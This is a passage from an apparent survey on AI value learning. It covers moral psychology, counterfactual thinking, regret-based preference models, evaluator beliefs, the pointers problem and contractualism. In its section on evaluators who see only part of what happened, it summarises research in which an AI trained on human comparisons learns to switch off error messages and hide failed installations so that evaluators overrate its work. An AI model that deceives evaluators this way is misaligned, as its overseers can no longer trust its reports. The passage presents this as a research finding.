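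Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people how likely the excuse is, or by adding that the neighbour had been sitting quietly and that the man objected only to his religion. If ratings then dropped back to between 5 and 10, that would show people had not become more tolerant of discrimination. This result is more likely, because few of them changed the moral rule when they could change anything.

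Outside the laboratory, people choose which alternatives to imagine, and they may choose convenient ones. Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, argue that this helps explain why moral judgments are inconsistent. Their examples are a voter who blames the president for policies that the voter believes almost damaged the economy, and a contractor who reassures herself that she could have cheated her client out of more. A value learner that compared how the contractor judges her own cheating with how she judges a competitor's might infer that she has two standards of honesty, when she might have one standard and imagine worse alternatives to her own cheating than to the competitor's.

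### Options that do not come to mind

People cannot weigh an option they never consider. *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) presents three studies suggesting that people often treat immoral acts as impossible unless they stop to think. Participants on an online labour market read about someone with a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible. Some had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while others had to wait 1.5 seconds before answering.

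Fast responders called immoral and irrational solutions impossible almost 40% of the time, according to TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Speed made no real difference for ordinary solutions, such as taking a taxi. People who had time to reflect still called about a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, the Harvard Gazette (2017) reports. Reflection therefore weakens the tendency to treat immoral acts as impossible, and even hurried people usually recognise that someone could do them.

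Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, which means they committed to their methods before collecting data. The effect varied with how immoral the act was. They also expected a wartime setting to change which acts seemed possible, but the results did not match this prediction.

These experiments leave some doubt about what participants meant. "You can't do that" often means that something is forbidden, and someone with 1.5 seconds to answer may not distinguish this from physical impossibility. The participants were also looking at a description of the immoral act, so it had already come to mind. Evidence on how people generate options for themselves is more relevant to a value learner. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews such research and concludes that people by default consider actions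 that are both likely and generally valuable.

If that is right, a learner that uses the noisy-choice rule can badly misjudge a person's values when an option doesn't occur to that person. Suppose reporting a theft is worth 1 more to a worker than silence, but reporting occurs to her on only 40% of the occasions when she sees a theft. When it does occur to her, she reports 73% of the time, so she reports 29% of the thefts she sees. A learner that assumes she always considers both options wrongly infers that reporting is worth about 0.9 less to her than silence. It would also predict that a poster advertising the reporting line would have no effect, but if the poster made her consider reporting every time, her reporting rate would rise from 29% to 73%.

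The same gap makes it hard to learn what people think of acts they rarely consider. Most workers who are short of time never think of forging the stock count. We can tell from their records that they don't forge it, but not how much inconvenience it would take to tempt them. An AI planner that searches every available action will find this option at once and have to score it, but the workers' choices provide little evidence of what the score should be. Sampling models of memory have a similar limitation, because they give no weight to cases that never come to mind.

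If people tend to think of acts that have generally turned out well, a learner should treat what fails to occur to them as weak evidence of what they value. A worker who has never thought of forging the count probably differs in values from one who thinks of it every month and resists.

### Recording what a person imagined

To interpret a person's moral judgments, a value learner has to know what the person was imagining when making them. Suppose it asks a worker how acceptable it is to take stock home, and she answers 8 out of 100. The next day, after wondering whether the company owes her colleague wages, she answers 47. Averaging the two answers to 27.5 would misrepresent her opinion of both cases. Concluding that her values had changed would also be a mistake if she had only been thinking of different facts.

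For choices between future acts, a simple correction is to give any option the person has pictured a small bonus:

score of an option = value of the option + b × (1 if the person pictured it, 0 if not)

Suppose people choose evenly between two snacks when they picture neither, but choose the pictured snack 55% of the time when they picture one. Under the noisy-choice rule, b, the value that picturing a snack adds to it, is then about 0.2. A learner with data on which snack each person pictured could subtract 0.2 from that snack's value and recover the original preference.

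Experimenters can estimate b because they decide at random which option each person pictures. Records of ordinary life rarely mention what people pictured, and even if they did, someone who likes an option may picture it more often for that reason. Subtracting the full difference between picturers and others would then remove some of her real preference along with the bonus. An assistant could instead vary its own prompts, but it would be influencing her choices in order to measure them. (Whether her answer before or after reflection should count is a separate question, for a later section.)

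### Scoring choices by regret

Some engineers have put a counterfactual directly into the formula for human preferences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, study people who compare two short clips of behaviour, such as two stretches of driving. The usual rule assumes that people prefer the clip in which the driver collects more reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the clip in which the driver makes better decisions, compared with what the driver could have done. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

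regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)]

Here V is the total reward that the best possible driving would collect from that position onwards. Regret in this sense is a quantity, whether or not anyone feels it. The probability that a person prefers clip A follows the noisy-choice rule, with regret in place of reward and the order reversed because less regret is better:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

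Suppose each move costs a delivery driver 1 point and a delivery earns 10. Each of these clips shows three moves:

| Clip | Reward in the clip | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: starts 5 squares from the customer and drives straight towards them | −3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| B: starts 5 squares away and drives in the opposite direction | −3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| C: starts 1 square away, makes a pointless detour, then delivers | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

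Clips A and B contain the same reward, so the usual rule predicts that people will choose each half the time. The regret model predicts that more than 99% will prefer A, which is surely closer to the truth. Clip C contains 10 points more reward than A, so the usual rule predicts that almost everyone will prefer C. The regret model predicts that 88% will prefer A, because the driver in C was lucky to start next door and then wasted two moves. This prediction is less obviously right, since some people might reasonably care more that the parcel arrived.

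Knox and colleagues taught people a simulated driving task and collected their preferences between clips. Regret predicted those preferences better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model produced driving that matched people's preferences better. They also proved that, with unlimited data, a learner using the regret model can find a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one, while a learner using the total-reward model cannot always do so. The proof assumes that people judge by regret, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. The regret model replaces one assumption about how values produce choices with another that seems to describe people better, at least in this task.

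In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues examined what happens if people judge by regret but engineers assume the usual rule. The resulting scores approximate how much worse each action is than the best one available (the optimal advantage), not the action's reward. In the delivery example, driving towards the customer scores 0 and driving away scores −2.

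Those scores work well enough for choosing actions while the roads stay the same. But suppose roadworks close the direct route, and the quickest way to the customer now starts in the opposite direction. The true rewards, 10 for a delivery and −1 for each move, would still lead the driver to the customer. The learned scores would penalise setting off that way, because they combine what people want with the old road layout.

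The regret model also assumes that people compare a driver's route with the best possible one, but they can only compare it with routes they think of. Suppose an unmarked alley would save four moves. A viewer who has never noticed it sees nothing wrong with a driver who takes the main road, while the formula gives that driver a regret of 4. To fit the viewer's approval, the learner may have to infer that people assign a penalty of at least 4 points to driving through the alley. An assistant would then keep steering them away from a shortcut they would have been glad to use. One remedy would be to calculate V using only the actions people are likely to consider, although someone would first have to find out which those are.

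Changing what people think about can change how well a preference model fits their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people the quantities in a preference model, trained them to use the model, or reworded the question. Each approach brought people's answers closer to the chosen model, although the researchers were not trying to change what people wanted. A value learner can make answers easier to interpret by telling people what to compare, but it is slightly worrying that this requires deciding for them which comparison matters.

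### Armstrong's short hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors. Armstrong later proposed looking for values in the comparisons people make in their heads. His *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) starts from these comparisons, which he calls partial preferences. When the worker thinks "it would be better if he were caught than if I had to report him", she compares two imagined situations that differ in a few respects and leaves everything else in the background. Armstrong proposes to treat such a comparison as a small piece of her values. He gets around his own proof by also assuming that these comparisons express what a person wants.

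Many comparisons never come up on their own, so the system would also use short hypothetical questions that are new to the person. It would then put the partial preferences on a common scale and combine them into a single utility function, a rule that scores whole situations. It would also take into account her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less timid. Armstrong keeps the hypotheticals short because a long series could lead a person to almost any answer, and that answer might depend more on the questions than on her.

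A short hypothetical has an advantage over a record of behaviour because the question shows at least part of what the person was asked to imagine. It can also cover options that would not have occurred to her. For example, the system could ask the warehouse worker what she would do if the reporting line were anonymous.

Even short questions can influence the answers. Tepe and Byrne's participants raised their ratings by tens of points after spending 20 seconds on one unfinished sentence. In the stimulation experiment, picturing help for 12 seconds was associated with a 1.2-point increase in willingness on a seven-point scale. The imagined setting can also matter. People gave more after picturing help in a familiar museum than in an unfamiliar canyon, though they probably would not say that the setting changes how much a stranger needs help.

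People also fill in details that a question leaves out. If two workers are asked whether they would report a colleague for theft, one may picture a man stealing to pay for medicine and the other a man selling stolen stock online. They could give opposite answers even if they shared every value. Since imagination changed what people said more than what they gave, their answers need checking against real choices wherever possible.

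In a more careful version of the proposal, the system would therefore ask the same question several times, changing one detail at a time. If the worker would report her colleague whether he was in the loading bay or the car park, her answer probably does not depend on the location. If she would report him unless the company owed him wages, the system has learned that she objects to theft but does not count what he did as theft when he is owed wages. It could not have learned this from a single answer.

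## Beliefs about the world and about other minds

The worker who would report her colleague unless the company owed him wages might be wrong about the wages. If she believes in a debt that does not exist, she will keep quiet about something she would otherwise report, and a value learner needs to know about her belief to interpret her silence. Her colleague could also be wrong. Suppose she knows that the company has paid him in full, but he sincerely thinks it has not. She may still judge him less harshly than a man who knew he had no claim. Her own beliefs about the debt are the same in both cases, so to explain the difference, the learner has to represent her as someone who judges people by what they believe and intend.

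### Inferring beliefs and values together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers what people want and what they believe at the same time. It considers many possible diners, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they think are open, how easily they give in to temptation and how erratic they are. For each one, it works out how likely that diner would have been to take the observed route:

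probability of a diner, given the route ∝ probability of the route, given that diner × prior probability of that diner

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the prior probability is how plausible the diner was before the program saw the route.

In one example, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café, and a noodle shop in the area is closed. She may have been avoiding the temptation of a donut shop on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but it gives no evidence of how much she likes them if she knew it was closed.

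Evans and his colleagues compared the program with people. In one test, a diner went to a donut shop on two outings out of three. Even so, 54% of 50 participants inferred that she preferred the vegetarian café, and the program gave that a probability of 59%. When other participants explained a route in their own words, they often mentioned false beliefs, as the program did. These results show that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct, because the diners were imaginary and had no real preferences to check.

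The assumed belief can completely change the inferred value. Suppose a donor can either give $100 a month to a charity that treats sick children or spend the money on herself, which is worth 4 to her. She gives 73% of the time, so by the noisy-choice rule a gift is worth 1 more than the alternative, or 5. The charity is a poor one that treats only one child for every $100, but its leaflet claims ten, and she believes the leaflet. Three assumptions about her fit her gifts equally well:

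| What the learner assumes | Inferred value | How often she would give if told the truth | Value to her of $100 for a charity that treats four children |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks $100 treats ten children | 0.5 per child | 3% | 2 |
| She knows that $100 treats one child | 5 per child | 73% | 20 |
| She likes supporting this charity, whatever it does | 5 per gift | 73% | 0 |

Only the first row is right. On that estimate, even the better charity is worth less to her than spending the money herself. An assistant that relied on the second row might give away her savings, and one that relied on the third would keep funding the worse charity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses the mistake in the third row, where a learner treats something a person values for its results as valuable in itself, and proves for a simple example that even slightly confusing the two can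 lead to severe misalignment.

More records of her gifts would not help, since all three rows predict the same 73%, but evidence about her beliefs would. The learner could ask her how many children she thinks the charity treats, or tell her the truth and see whether she stops giving. As with the anonymous reporting line, it would have to assume that the news changes only what she believes. Its estimate of her beliefs also has to be accurate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that errors in modelled beliefs add a separate term to the error in the estimated reward, beyond the usual error from limited data.

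People's beliefs about what others will do can hide their values in the same way. Suppose a warehouse worker assigns a value of 3 to a theft being reported, by anyone, and -1 to making the report herself. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody else will report it, her own report adds only 0.3 in expected value before subtracting the 1, and she makes it 33% of the time. If she thinks the chance is 10%, her report adds 2.7, and she makes it 85% of the time. A learner that ignored this belief would infer from the first case that she prefers to stay silent. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards in groups, therefore scores each person's action using that person's beliefs about what the others will do.

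### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who compare AI systems' answers or actions also have beliefs about what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only a log of an AI's work. It assumes that these evaluators follow the noisy-choice rule but score each log by averaging over what they think might have happened.

One of their examples is an AI that installs software and can switch off error messages. To use simple numbers, suppose installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and not trying 0. Installing openly is then worth 1 on average, and installing with the messages off is worth 0.5. But if the installation fails with the messages off, the evaluator sees an empty log. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI never tried and a 10% chance that it hid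 a failure, so she scores the empty log at −0.5. She therefore values installing with the messages off at 2.75 on average, and installing openly at 1. If engineers train the AI on her comparisons, it will learn to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem applies when each course of events always produces the same log, and when the behaviour that standard training favours is different from the behaviour that is really best. Compared with the best behaviour, the trained AI must then do at least one of two things:

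- Deceptive inflation: it makes evaluators overestimate its work by more, and so earns a better score.
- Overjustification: it reduces how much evaluators underestimate its work, but does worse work as a result. An example is a student who spends a whole meeting proving to her adviser that she worked hard last week, which leaves no time to plan the next one.

More suspicious evaluators would not reliably solve the problem. An evaluator who thought that 90% of empty logs hid a failure would stop rewarding the trick above. But some programs print nothing when they install correctly. For those programs, a suspicious evaluator teaches the AI to print long logs that nobody wants to read. An evaluator who trusts empty logs teaches it to skip the installation, because skipping it leaves the same empty log as a successful install.

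A better solution is to tell the learner what evaluators believe. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best behaviour. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because, as they also prove, a learner cannot detect any change in the evaluator's values that averages out to zero under her beliefs, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of those beliefs. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI switched off the error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and scores the log at 6, she may value both at 6, or she may value the installation at 2 with the messages on and 10 with them off. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would again teach the AI to hide errors.

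Without such ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result about discounting.

Nobody reading a long log imagines every possible course of events and gives each a probability. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more realistic model, in which evaluators think about a limited number of features:

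score = sum over features of (how strongly the evaluator thinks the feature is present × how much she values it)

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand had grasped it. A learner that represented this mistaken belief could infer that the evaluators wanted the hand to grasp the ball, not hover in front of it.

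A mistaken evaluator can still be informative if the learner knows about her mistake. Suppose she scores three computer programs, all of which work:

| Program | Does it have a security hole? | Does she think it has one? | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 5 |
| B | Yes | No | 5 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −3 |

A learner that knows her beliefs infers that she values a working program at 5 and a security hole at −8. A learner that assumes she notices everything must fit B and C with a single value for the hole, and its best fit is −4, half the correct penalty. Without program C, even the first learner could not infer how she values security holes, because she would never have knowingly scored a program with one.

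Lang and Forré's main theorem generalises this. If the evaluator's descriptions of everything she scored, mistakes included, can be added, subtracted and scaled to produce the true description of anything the AI might do, then her scores determine how much she values all of it. Another of their theorems shows that the learner doesn't need to know her beliefs exactly. It can use a broader model of them, as long as that model can express every combination of values and scores that the true one allows. The broader model gives the right values if it also leaves no ambiguity, but broader models tend to leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the features that large AI models already use internally, though they did not test this. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects that methods of this kind depend on measurable belief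 states, which limits their use in open-ended tasks.

Evaluators also have beliefs about what an AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the short road saves time worth 5 points, and going over the edge loses 100 points. The short road is then better by 5 points for a car that never goes over, but worse by 5 on average for a car with a 10% chance of going over. Two evaluators with the same values could therefore prefer different roads because they disagree about how well the car drives.

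The regret model in the previous section assumes that evaluators compare the car with the best possible driver. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, evaluators instead compare it with how they expect it to drive after training. In their experiment, changing participants' beliefs about the car's abilities significantly changed which behaviour the participants preferred. Their simulations suggest that evaluators should often not assume perfect driving, because a car that learns to prefer the cliff road may not drive well enough to stay on it.

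### Values that depend on a person's own concepts

In all these methods, the learner and the person describe the world in the same terms. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that they may not, and that this makes it hard even to define what a learner should learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People mostly value things that they infer and do not directly observe, such as a friend's happiness.
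2. They want those things to be real. Someone who hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is happy does not merely want to believe it, and may never find out.
3. But those things belong to the person's own picture of the world, and that picture may be wrong. A person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy.
4. If an AI uses the person's picture, it inherits the errors. If it uses its own, it may contain nothing that matches what the person values.

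The learner therefore has to translate between the two pictures, and people's behaviour is little help. Suppose a man values his friend's happiness at 10 and thinks she is happy 90% of the time when she smiles and 10% of the time when she does not. He then acts exactly like somebody who cares only about smiles and values a smile at 9 and its absence at 1. The difference becomes important when an AI can produce smiles without happiness. In Wentworth's own example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. They give a low rank to any world where they notice a mass grave, so the AI learns to keep mass graves out of the news.

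The problem is older than Wentworth's essay. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) addresses what an AI should do with its goals when it replaces its model of the world with a better one. It proposes matching each state in the new model to states in the old one so that the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible, then scoring the new state by the old values. This should work for a friend's happiness if both models contain something that behaves like it. But the method would also find a nearest match for ghosts, even if the person would reject that match.

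In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Richard Ngo argued that an advanced AI will understand very well what people mean by their words, so the translation will already exist inside it. Wentworth answered that the designers would still have to find that concept in the AI and make it the goal. Ngo called this a problem of motivation, and he seems right that it differs from the problem of understanding. An AI that knows exactly what happiness is might not care about it, and fixing that would require different tools from correcting an AI that had confused happiness with smiling.

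Abram Demski objected to imposing any translation from outside. People already have ways of coping when something they valued turns out not to exist, and he thinks an AI should learn which of these they endorse. Someone whose morality rests on pleasing her ancestors might stop believing they can be pleased. Facts about ancestors don't determine whether she should then drop the values that depended on them, keep those values for other reasons, or keep honouring her ancestors in a more abstract sense.

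Demski also thinks an AI should start from a person's beliefs as well as her values, because otherwise it could make plans that she has good reason to distrust. People's beliefs are often badly wrong, so he thinks the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. Vanessa Kosoy added that people learn, so their values have to make sense under every picture of the world they might come to accept.

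Charlie Steiner doubted that people have one true set of values to translate. He compared values to fractions that approximate pi, where 22/7 is simpler, 355/113 is more accurate, and neither is the true one. Wentworth replied that even if a person has several sets of values, each still depends on her concepts. On that view the translation problem remains, and it is still unclear which set a learner should translate.

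The practical risk depends on how often translation fails. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, and proves that the guarantee still holds if the conditions are met only approximately. It also points to evidence that people and AI systems already share many concepts. Concepts like trees and smiles therefore probably translate, but dignity and loyalty are less certain, so a learner should check its translation of those against cases that the person has judged.

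### Judging people by what they meant to do

Intention and accident are among the concepts that a learner has to translate. Psychologists study them with stories that vary what a person believes separately from what happens. For example, a woman might put white powder in her friend's coffee, believing in some versions that it is sugar and in others that it is poison, and the friend either dies or is fine. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* describes an experiment in which adults gave more weight to whether a person meant to cause harm than to whether they caused it. Children learn to do this. According to *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training*, children who can recognise someone else's false belief are more lenient about accidents, although the test of this ability also requires more general mental skills.

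Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, scanned people while they judged characters' actions in stories. The right temporoparietal junction, which people use to think about other minds, responded most to attempted harm, where a character is condemned for a belief although nobody gets hurt.

In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested whether moral judgment depends on this brain area, which a scan cannot show. They disrupted the area with magnetic pulses before people judged the stories in one experiment and during the judgment in another. Both times, people relied less on what the person in the story believed than when the pulses targeted a control site, and they judged attempted harm more permissible.

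Later experiments agree that stimulating the area can change moral judgments, but not on which ones:

- *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments* used a weak electric current and, as its title indicates, found an effect in the opposite direction from the magnetic pulses.
- In a study described in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a current meant to suppress the right side and excite the left reduced blame for failed attempts. The reverse arrangement increased blame for successful harm.
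- *Disruption on right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation affects moral judgment* (2021) found that it made no difference whether the story was told in the first or third person.

In *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016) note that stimulation sometimes affects mainly judgments of attempted harm and sometimes mainly judgments of accidents. They suggest that the area has more than one function and that different methods interfere with different functions. That is possible, but chance would also produce inconsistent results if the effects were small. A value learner needs to know that people judge by intention, but not which part of the brain is responsible. The behavioural evidence that people judge this way is much stronger than the stimulation evidence.

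A reward function that scores only outcomes cannot express such judgments. Suppose someone rates the four versions of the coffee story for wrongness, from 0 to 100:

| | The friend dies | The friend is fine |
|---|---|---|
| The woman thinks the powder is poison | Murder: 100 | Attempted murder: 80 |
| The woman thinks the powder is sugar | Accident: 20 | Ordinary cup of coffee: 0 |

A function of outcomes can give only one score for a death and one for no death. If the four cases appear equally often in the training data, the best fit is 60 for a death and 40 for no death. The learner then rates the accident as worse than the attempted murder, and gives the attempted murder the same score as an ordinary cup of coffee. Scoring acts as well as outcomes solved the footbridge problem, but it does not help here because the woman does the same thing in every case. The learner has to include her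 beliefs and aims in its description of what happened. It can then fit all four ratings with 80 for intending a death and 20 for causing one.

Even if intentions matter only because they predict outcomes, as defenders of outcome-only values could argue, an AI system would have to represent intentions to make the predictions. For example, a woman who has tried to poison her friend may try again, which would justify treating her differently from someone who had made a cup of coffee. A system that assumed intentions matter only for prediction would also be wrong about anyone who condemns the attempt even when the woman can never repeat it.

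Outcomes still affect moral judgments. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* describes a theory in which one process judges whether a person caused harm and another judges what the person intended. In *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017) report that people whose brains responded more strongly to a victim's pain judged harm more severely, and they note that even unintended harm affects moral judgments. The weight people give to intention also depends on the kind of wrong. In *Asking 'why?' enhances theory of mind when evaluating harm but not purity*, Dungan and Young (2019) report that intention matters more to judgments of harm, such as assault, than to judgments of acts that people consider impure, such as incest. An AI system that learned the weight of intention from judgments of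 assault would therefore overestimate how much intention matters when people judge incest.

The warehouse worker's judgment of her colleague depends on what she thinks he believed. Suppose she rates the wrongness of knowingly stealing stock at 80, and of taking it while honestly believing the manager had agreed at 10. She thinks the two are equally likely in his case, so she rates what he did at 45. A learner that assumes she is sure he knew he was stealing would infer that she considers deliberate theft only about half as bad as she really does. It could avoid this mistake by asking her what she thinks he knew.

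## Rules, agreement and reasons

The warehouse worker might think it wrong to take home a roll of packing tape, even though she could use it and the company would never miss it. The company may not have a rule about tape. If a colleague asked why she didn't take a roll, she might well reply, "What if everyone took one?" People often reason this way about what is allowed, and their conclusions can differ both from what they would like and from what would do the most good. A learner that only saw her leave the tape could conclude that she did not want it.

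### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, call this way of judging universalisation. They argue that people imagine everybody feeling free to do the act, rather than everybody actually doing it, so their judgment depends on how many people would do it if they thought it was allowed. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, yet nobody thinks dentistry is wrong, because few people want to be dentists and the freedom to become one does no harm.

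The researchers tested this with acts that are harmless if a few people do them and disastrous if many do. In one story, 20 people on holiday fish in the same lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. It would do no harm if fewer than three people used it, but if more than seven did, the fish would be wiped out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and asks the others about it. In one version, none of them is interested. In the other, all of them would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that he will be the only one using it.

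Across this story and similar ones about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams, 76% of participants thought the act acceptable when nobody else was interested, and 44% when everybody was. John does the same thing with the same result in both versions. A learner that scores acts and outcomes separately could fit the footbridge and switch cases, but here it would have to predict the same judgment for both versions.

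Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a local norm against the hook, so a second experiment kept that restraint but removed the danger to the fish in one condition. Everyone at the lake would like the hook, but the others stick to traditional methods out of personal commitment. When more than five users would wipe out the fish, 51% of participants thought it was acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 93% when no number of users would do any harm.

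In a third experiment, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. Losing the fish would not hurt his business. Participants still judged him more harshly when the fishermen wanted to use the oil too (42% found his plan acceptable, compared with 71% when they did not). Participants seem to consider everyone's welfare, not only John's.

The model behind these predictions is

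P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(n) is how well things would go for everyone if they all did, and U(0) is how well things would go if nobody did. τ sets how strongly the difference between U(n) and U(0) affects the judgment, and a higher β makes the person stricter. This is the noisy-choice rule applied to two imagined worlds. Suppose τ is 1, β is −1 and U(0) is 0. If two people want to use the hook and nothing would change if they both did, a participant accepts John's plan 73% of the time. If ten people want to use it and the fishery would collapse, with a value of −3, the participant accepts the plan 12% of the time.

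Many people do not reason this way, at least about fishing hooks. When 350 people judged the story with six different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always accepted John's plan and 18% never did. Among the remaining 27%, acceptance fell mainly where the number of interested fishermen passed the danger point, even when the researchers moved that point. These percentages may not apply to people in general, because the researchers excluded another 350 people who failed questions about the story.

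Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker version of the pattern. Most gave the same answer whether or not other children were interested, but of the 37 who changed their answer, 26 changed it in the predicted direction. People also reason this way about cases that don't involve shared resources. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes a study of queue-jumping in which people's judgments depended partly on what would happen if everyone could always jump the queue.

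A learner could explain why the warehouse worker leaves the tape by assigning a penalty to taking it, like the one for pushing the man off the footbridge. But a fixed penalty would be wrong if her objection depended on how many colleagues also wanted tape. If the company had a box of left-handed gloves that only she could use, she might take a pair without qualms.

### When people think a rule may be broken

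Universalisation can produce a rule where none exists, but people also have to decide when an existing rule does not apply. Suppose a company requires progress reports by five o'clock on Friday, and an employee spends all day helping her supervisor with an emergency. Most people would probably let her send the report late, because the supervisor would obviously agree. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) call this reasoning virtual bargaining, in which people imagine what everyone affected would agree to if they could discuss it.

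In the first experiment, a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property without asking, such as painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. Each participant judged ten such requests at a single price, between $100 and $1 million. (For one group, the stranger threatened Hank's son instead.) Another 100 people estimated how much an owner would want for allowing each kind of damage. Participants were more willing to let Hank break the rule when the offer was larger, and less willing when an owner would want more compensation.

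Someone who only added up gains and losses would give similar answers, so the researchers also asked how much of the money Hank would owe his neighbour. Many people said half, while others named sums that rose with the compensation an owner would want. A neighbour might accept either deal, but someone who cared only about total welfare would have no reason to match the payment to the damage.

In a second experiment, participants could choose an option that did more good than paying Steve. Hank picks Steve, a stranger, from the phone book and is offered $1 million to paint Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose house somebody repainted by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42% thought Hank should accept the offer and pay only Steve, 2% wanted him to give the money to charity, and nobody thought he should pay only Carol. This is good evidence that people think Hank needs something like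 agreement from Steve in particular.

Another 42% thought Hank should refuse the offer. In the first experiment, about 60% of participants rejected all ten requests, and Levine and colleagues describe these participants' answers as fitting a strict rule. This description may overstate how strict people are, because each participant saw only one price. Someone who refused everything for $100 might have let Hank paint the mailbox for $1 million.

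According to Le Pargneux, people were also more willing to break the rule when the neighbour was reasonable and likely to agree, although the first test of this, with 145 people, gave only a borderline result. Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun later ran five experiments with 3,636 people, using real rewards. In one game, a player could destroy someone else's lottery ticket so that the organisers would hand out extra ones. Most participants thought the best move was to destroy the ticket and share the extra ones with its owner.

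### Agreement as the ideal and rules as shortcuts

*Resource rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman, builds these findings into a general theory of moral thinking. Contractualism is the philosophical view that people should act in ways that everyone affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Nobody has time to negotiate everything, so people use quicker and easier methods that usually lead to roughly the same result. On this theory, following rules and weighing consequences are both ways to approximate an agreement, whereas the dual-process account treats them as competing processes.

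The methods differ in how a person reaches the agreement and in how much it covers. For example, the warehouse worker could decide in any of these ways whether to leave early on a quiet evening:

| | An agreement about this evening | An agreement about how much each person's interests count | An agreement about a general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People really negotiate | She asks her colleagues | The staff decide how much weight to give to parents' needs | The staff vote on a rule for quiet evenings |
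| She imagines the negotiation | She considers whether they would say yes | She considers how little they would think she cared about them | She asks what would happen if everyone felt free to leave |
| She reuses an earlier result | She does what they agreed last time | She counts everyone's time equally | She follows the rota |

The theory predicts that people will make more effort when the stakes are high. Le Pargneux describes a test by Trujillo and colleagues, who varied the stakes in Hank's story. About a third of participants switched between following the rule and imagining a bargain, as the theory predicts. Another third always imagined a bargain, and the rest always followed the rule.

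Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should choose among these methods too. In their formula, the score of an arrangement is the product of everyone's gains from it, compared with having no arrangement:

mutual benefit = gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × …

A shift swap is scored by multiplying the two workers' gains, so gains of 3 and 2 score 6. Gains of 5 and 0.5 have a larger total but score only 2.5, and a swap that leaves either worker no better off scores 0. The AI should choose the method with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty for the effort it takes. Suppose following the rota would score 4 with no penalty and imagining the negotiation would score 6. The AI should imagine the negotiation if the penalty for doing so is 1, but follow the rota if it is 3.

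The researchers offer this as only one possible formula, and its result wrongly depends on the unit used to measure gains. Doubling the numbers for one worker's gains only changes the unit, but it doubles both scores while the cost stays at 3. The rota then scores 8 and the negotiation 12 − 3 = 9, so the AI would switch from the rota to negotiation.

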